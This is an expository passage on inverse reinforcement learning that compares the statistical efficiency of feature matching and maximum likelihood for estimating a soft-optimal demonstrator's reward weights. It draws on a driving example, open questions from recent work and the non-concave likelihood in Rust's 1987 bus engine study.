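When roadworks close route C on half of all days, a soft-optimal driver with weight ln 2 has a mileage variance of 0.48, of which 0.09 is luck. The effective dimension is 1.22, so feature matching needs about 22 percent more trips than maximum likelihood for the same accuracy. At a weight of 2.49, most of the variance is luck and the effective dimension is 3.5. With 100 trips at that weight, the standard error of the estimated weight is 0.66 under feature matching and 0.35 under maximum likelihood.

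Feature matching therefore wastes data, while maximum likelihood uses the data fully but its objective need not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable, even when the states and actions fit in a small table. They expect that an analysis like theirs would show that maximum likelihood achieves the optimal rate for soft-optimal demonstrators. This proof would be harder because the curvature of the sampled likelihood depends on the data, whereas the curvature of the dual loss does not.

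Convexity can also fail outside constructed examples. Zeng and colleagues note that, without discounting, the likelihood is not concave for one group of buses in John Rust's 1987 study of engine replacement. The likelihood may still have no false peak, but the usual guarantee against one is missing.

The economists' nested pseudo-likelihood is a partial answer for large samples. Rawat and Rust report that noise in its first estimate of the policy has no effect on the weights in the large-sample limit. A modeler could also start a likelihood search from the feature-matching estimate, since both estimates approach the true weights as the record grows if the demonstrator is soft-optimal. But nobody has proved that either procedure reaches the best weights for a record of a given size.
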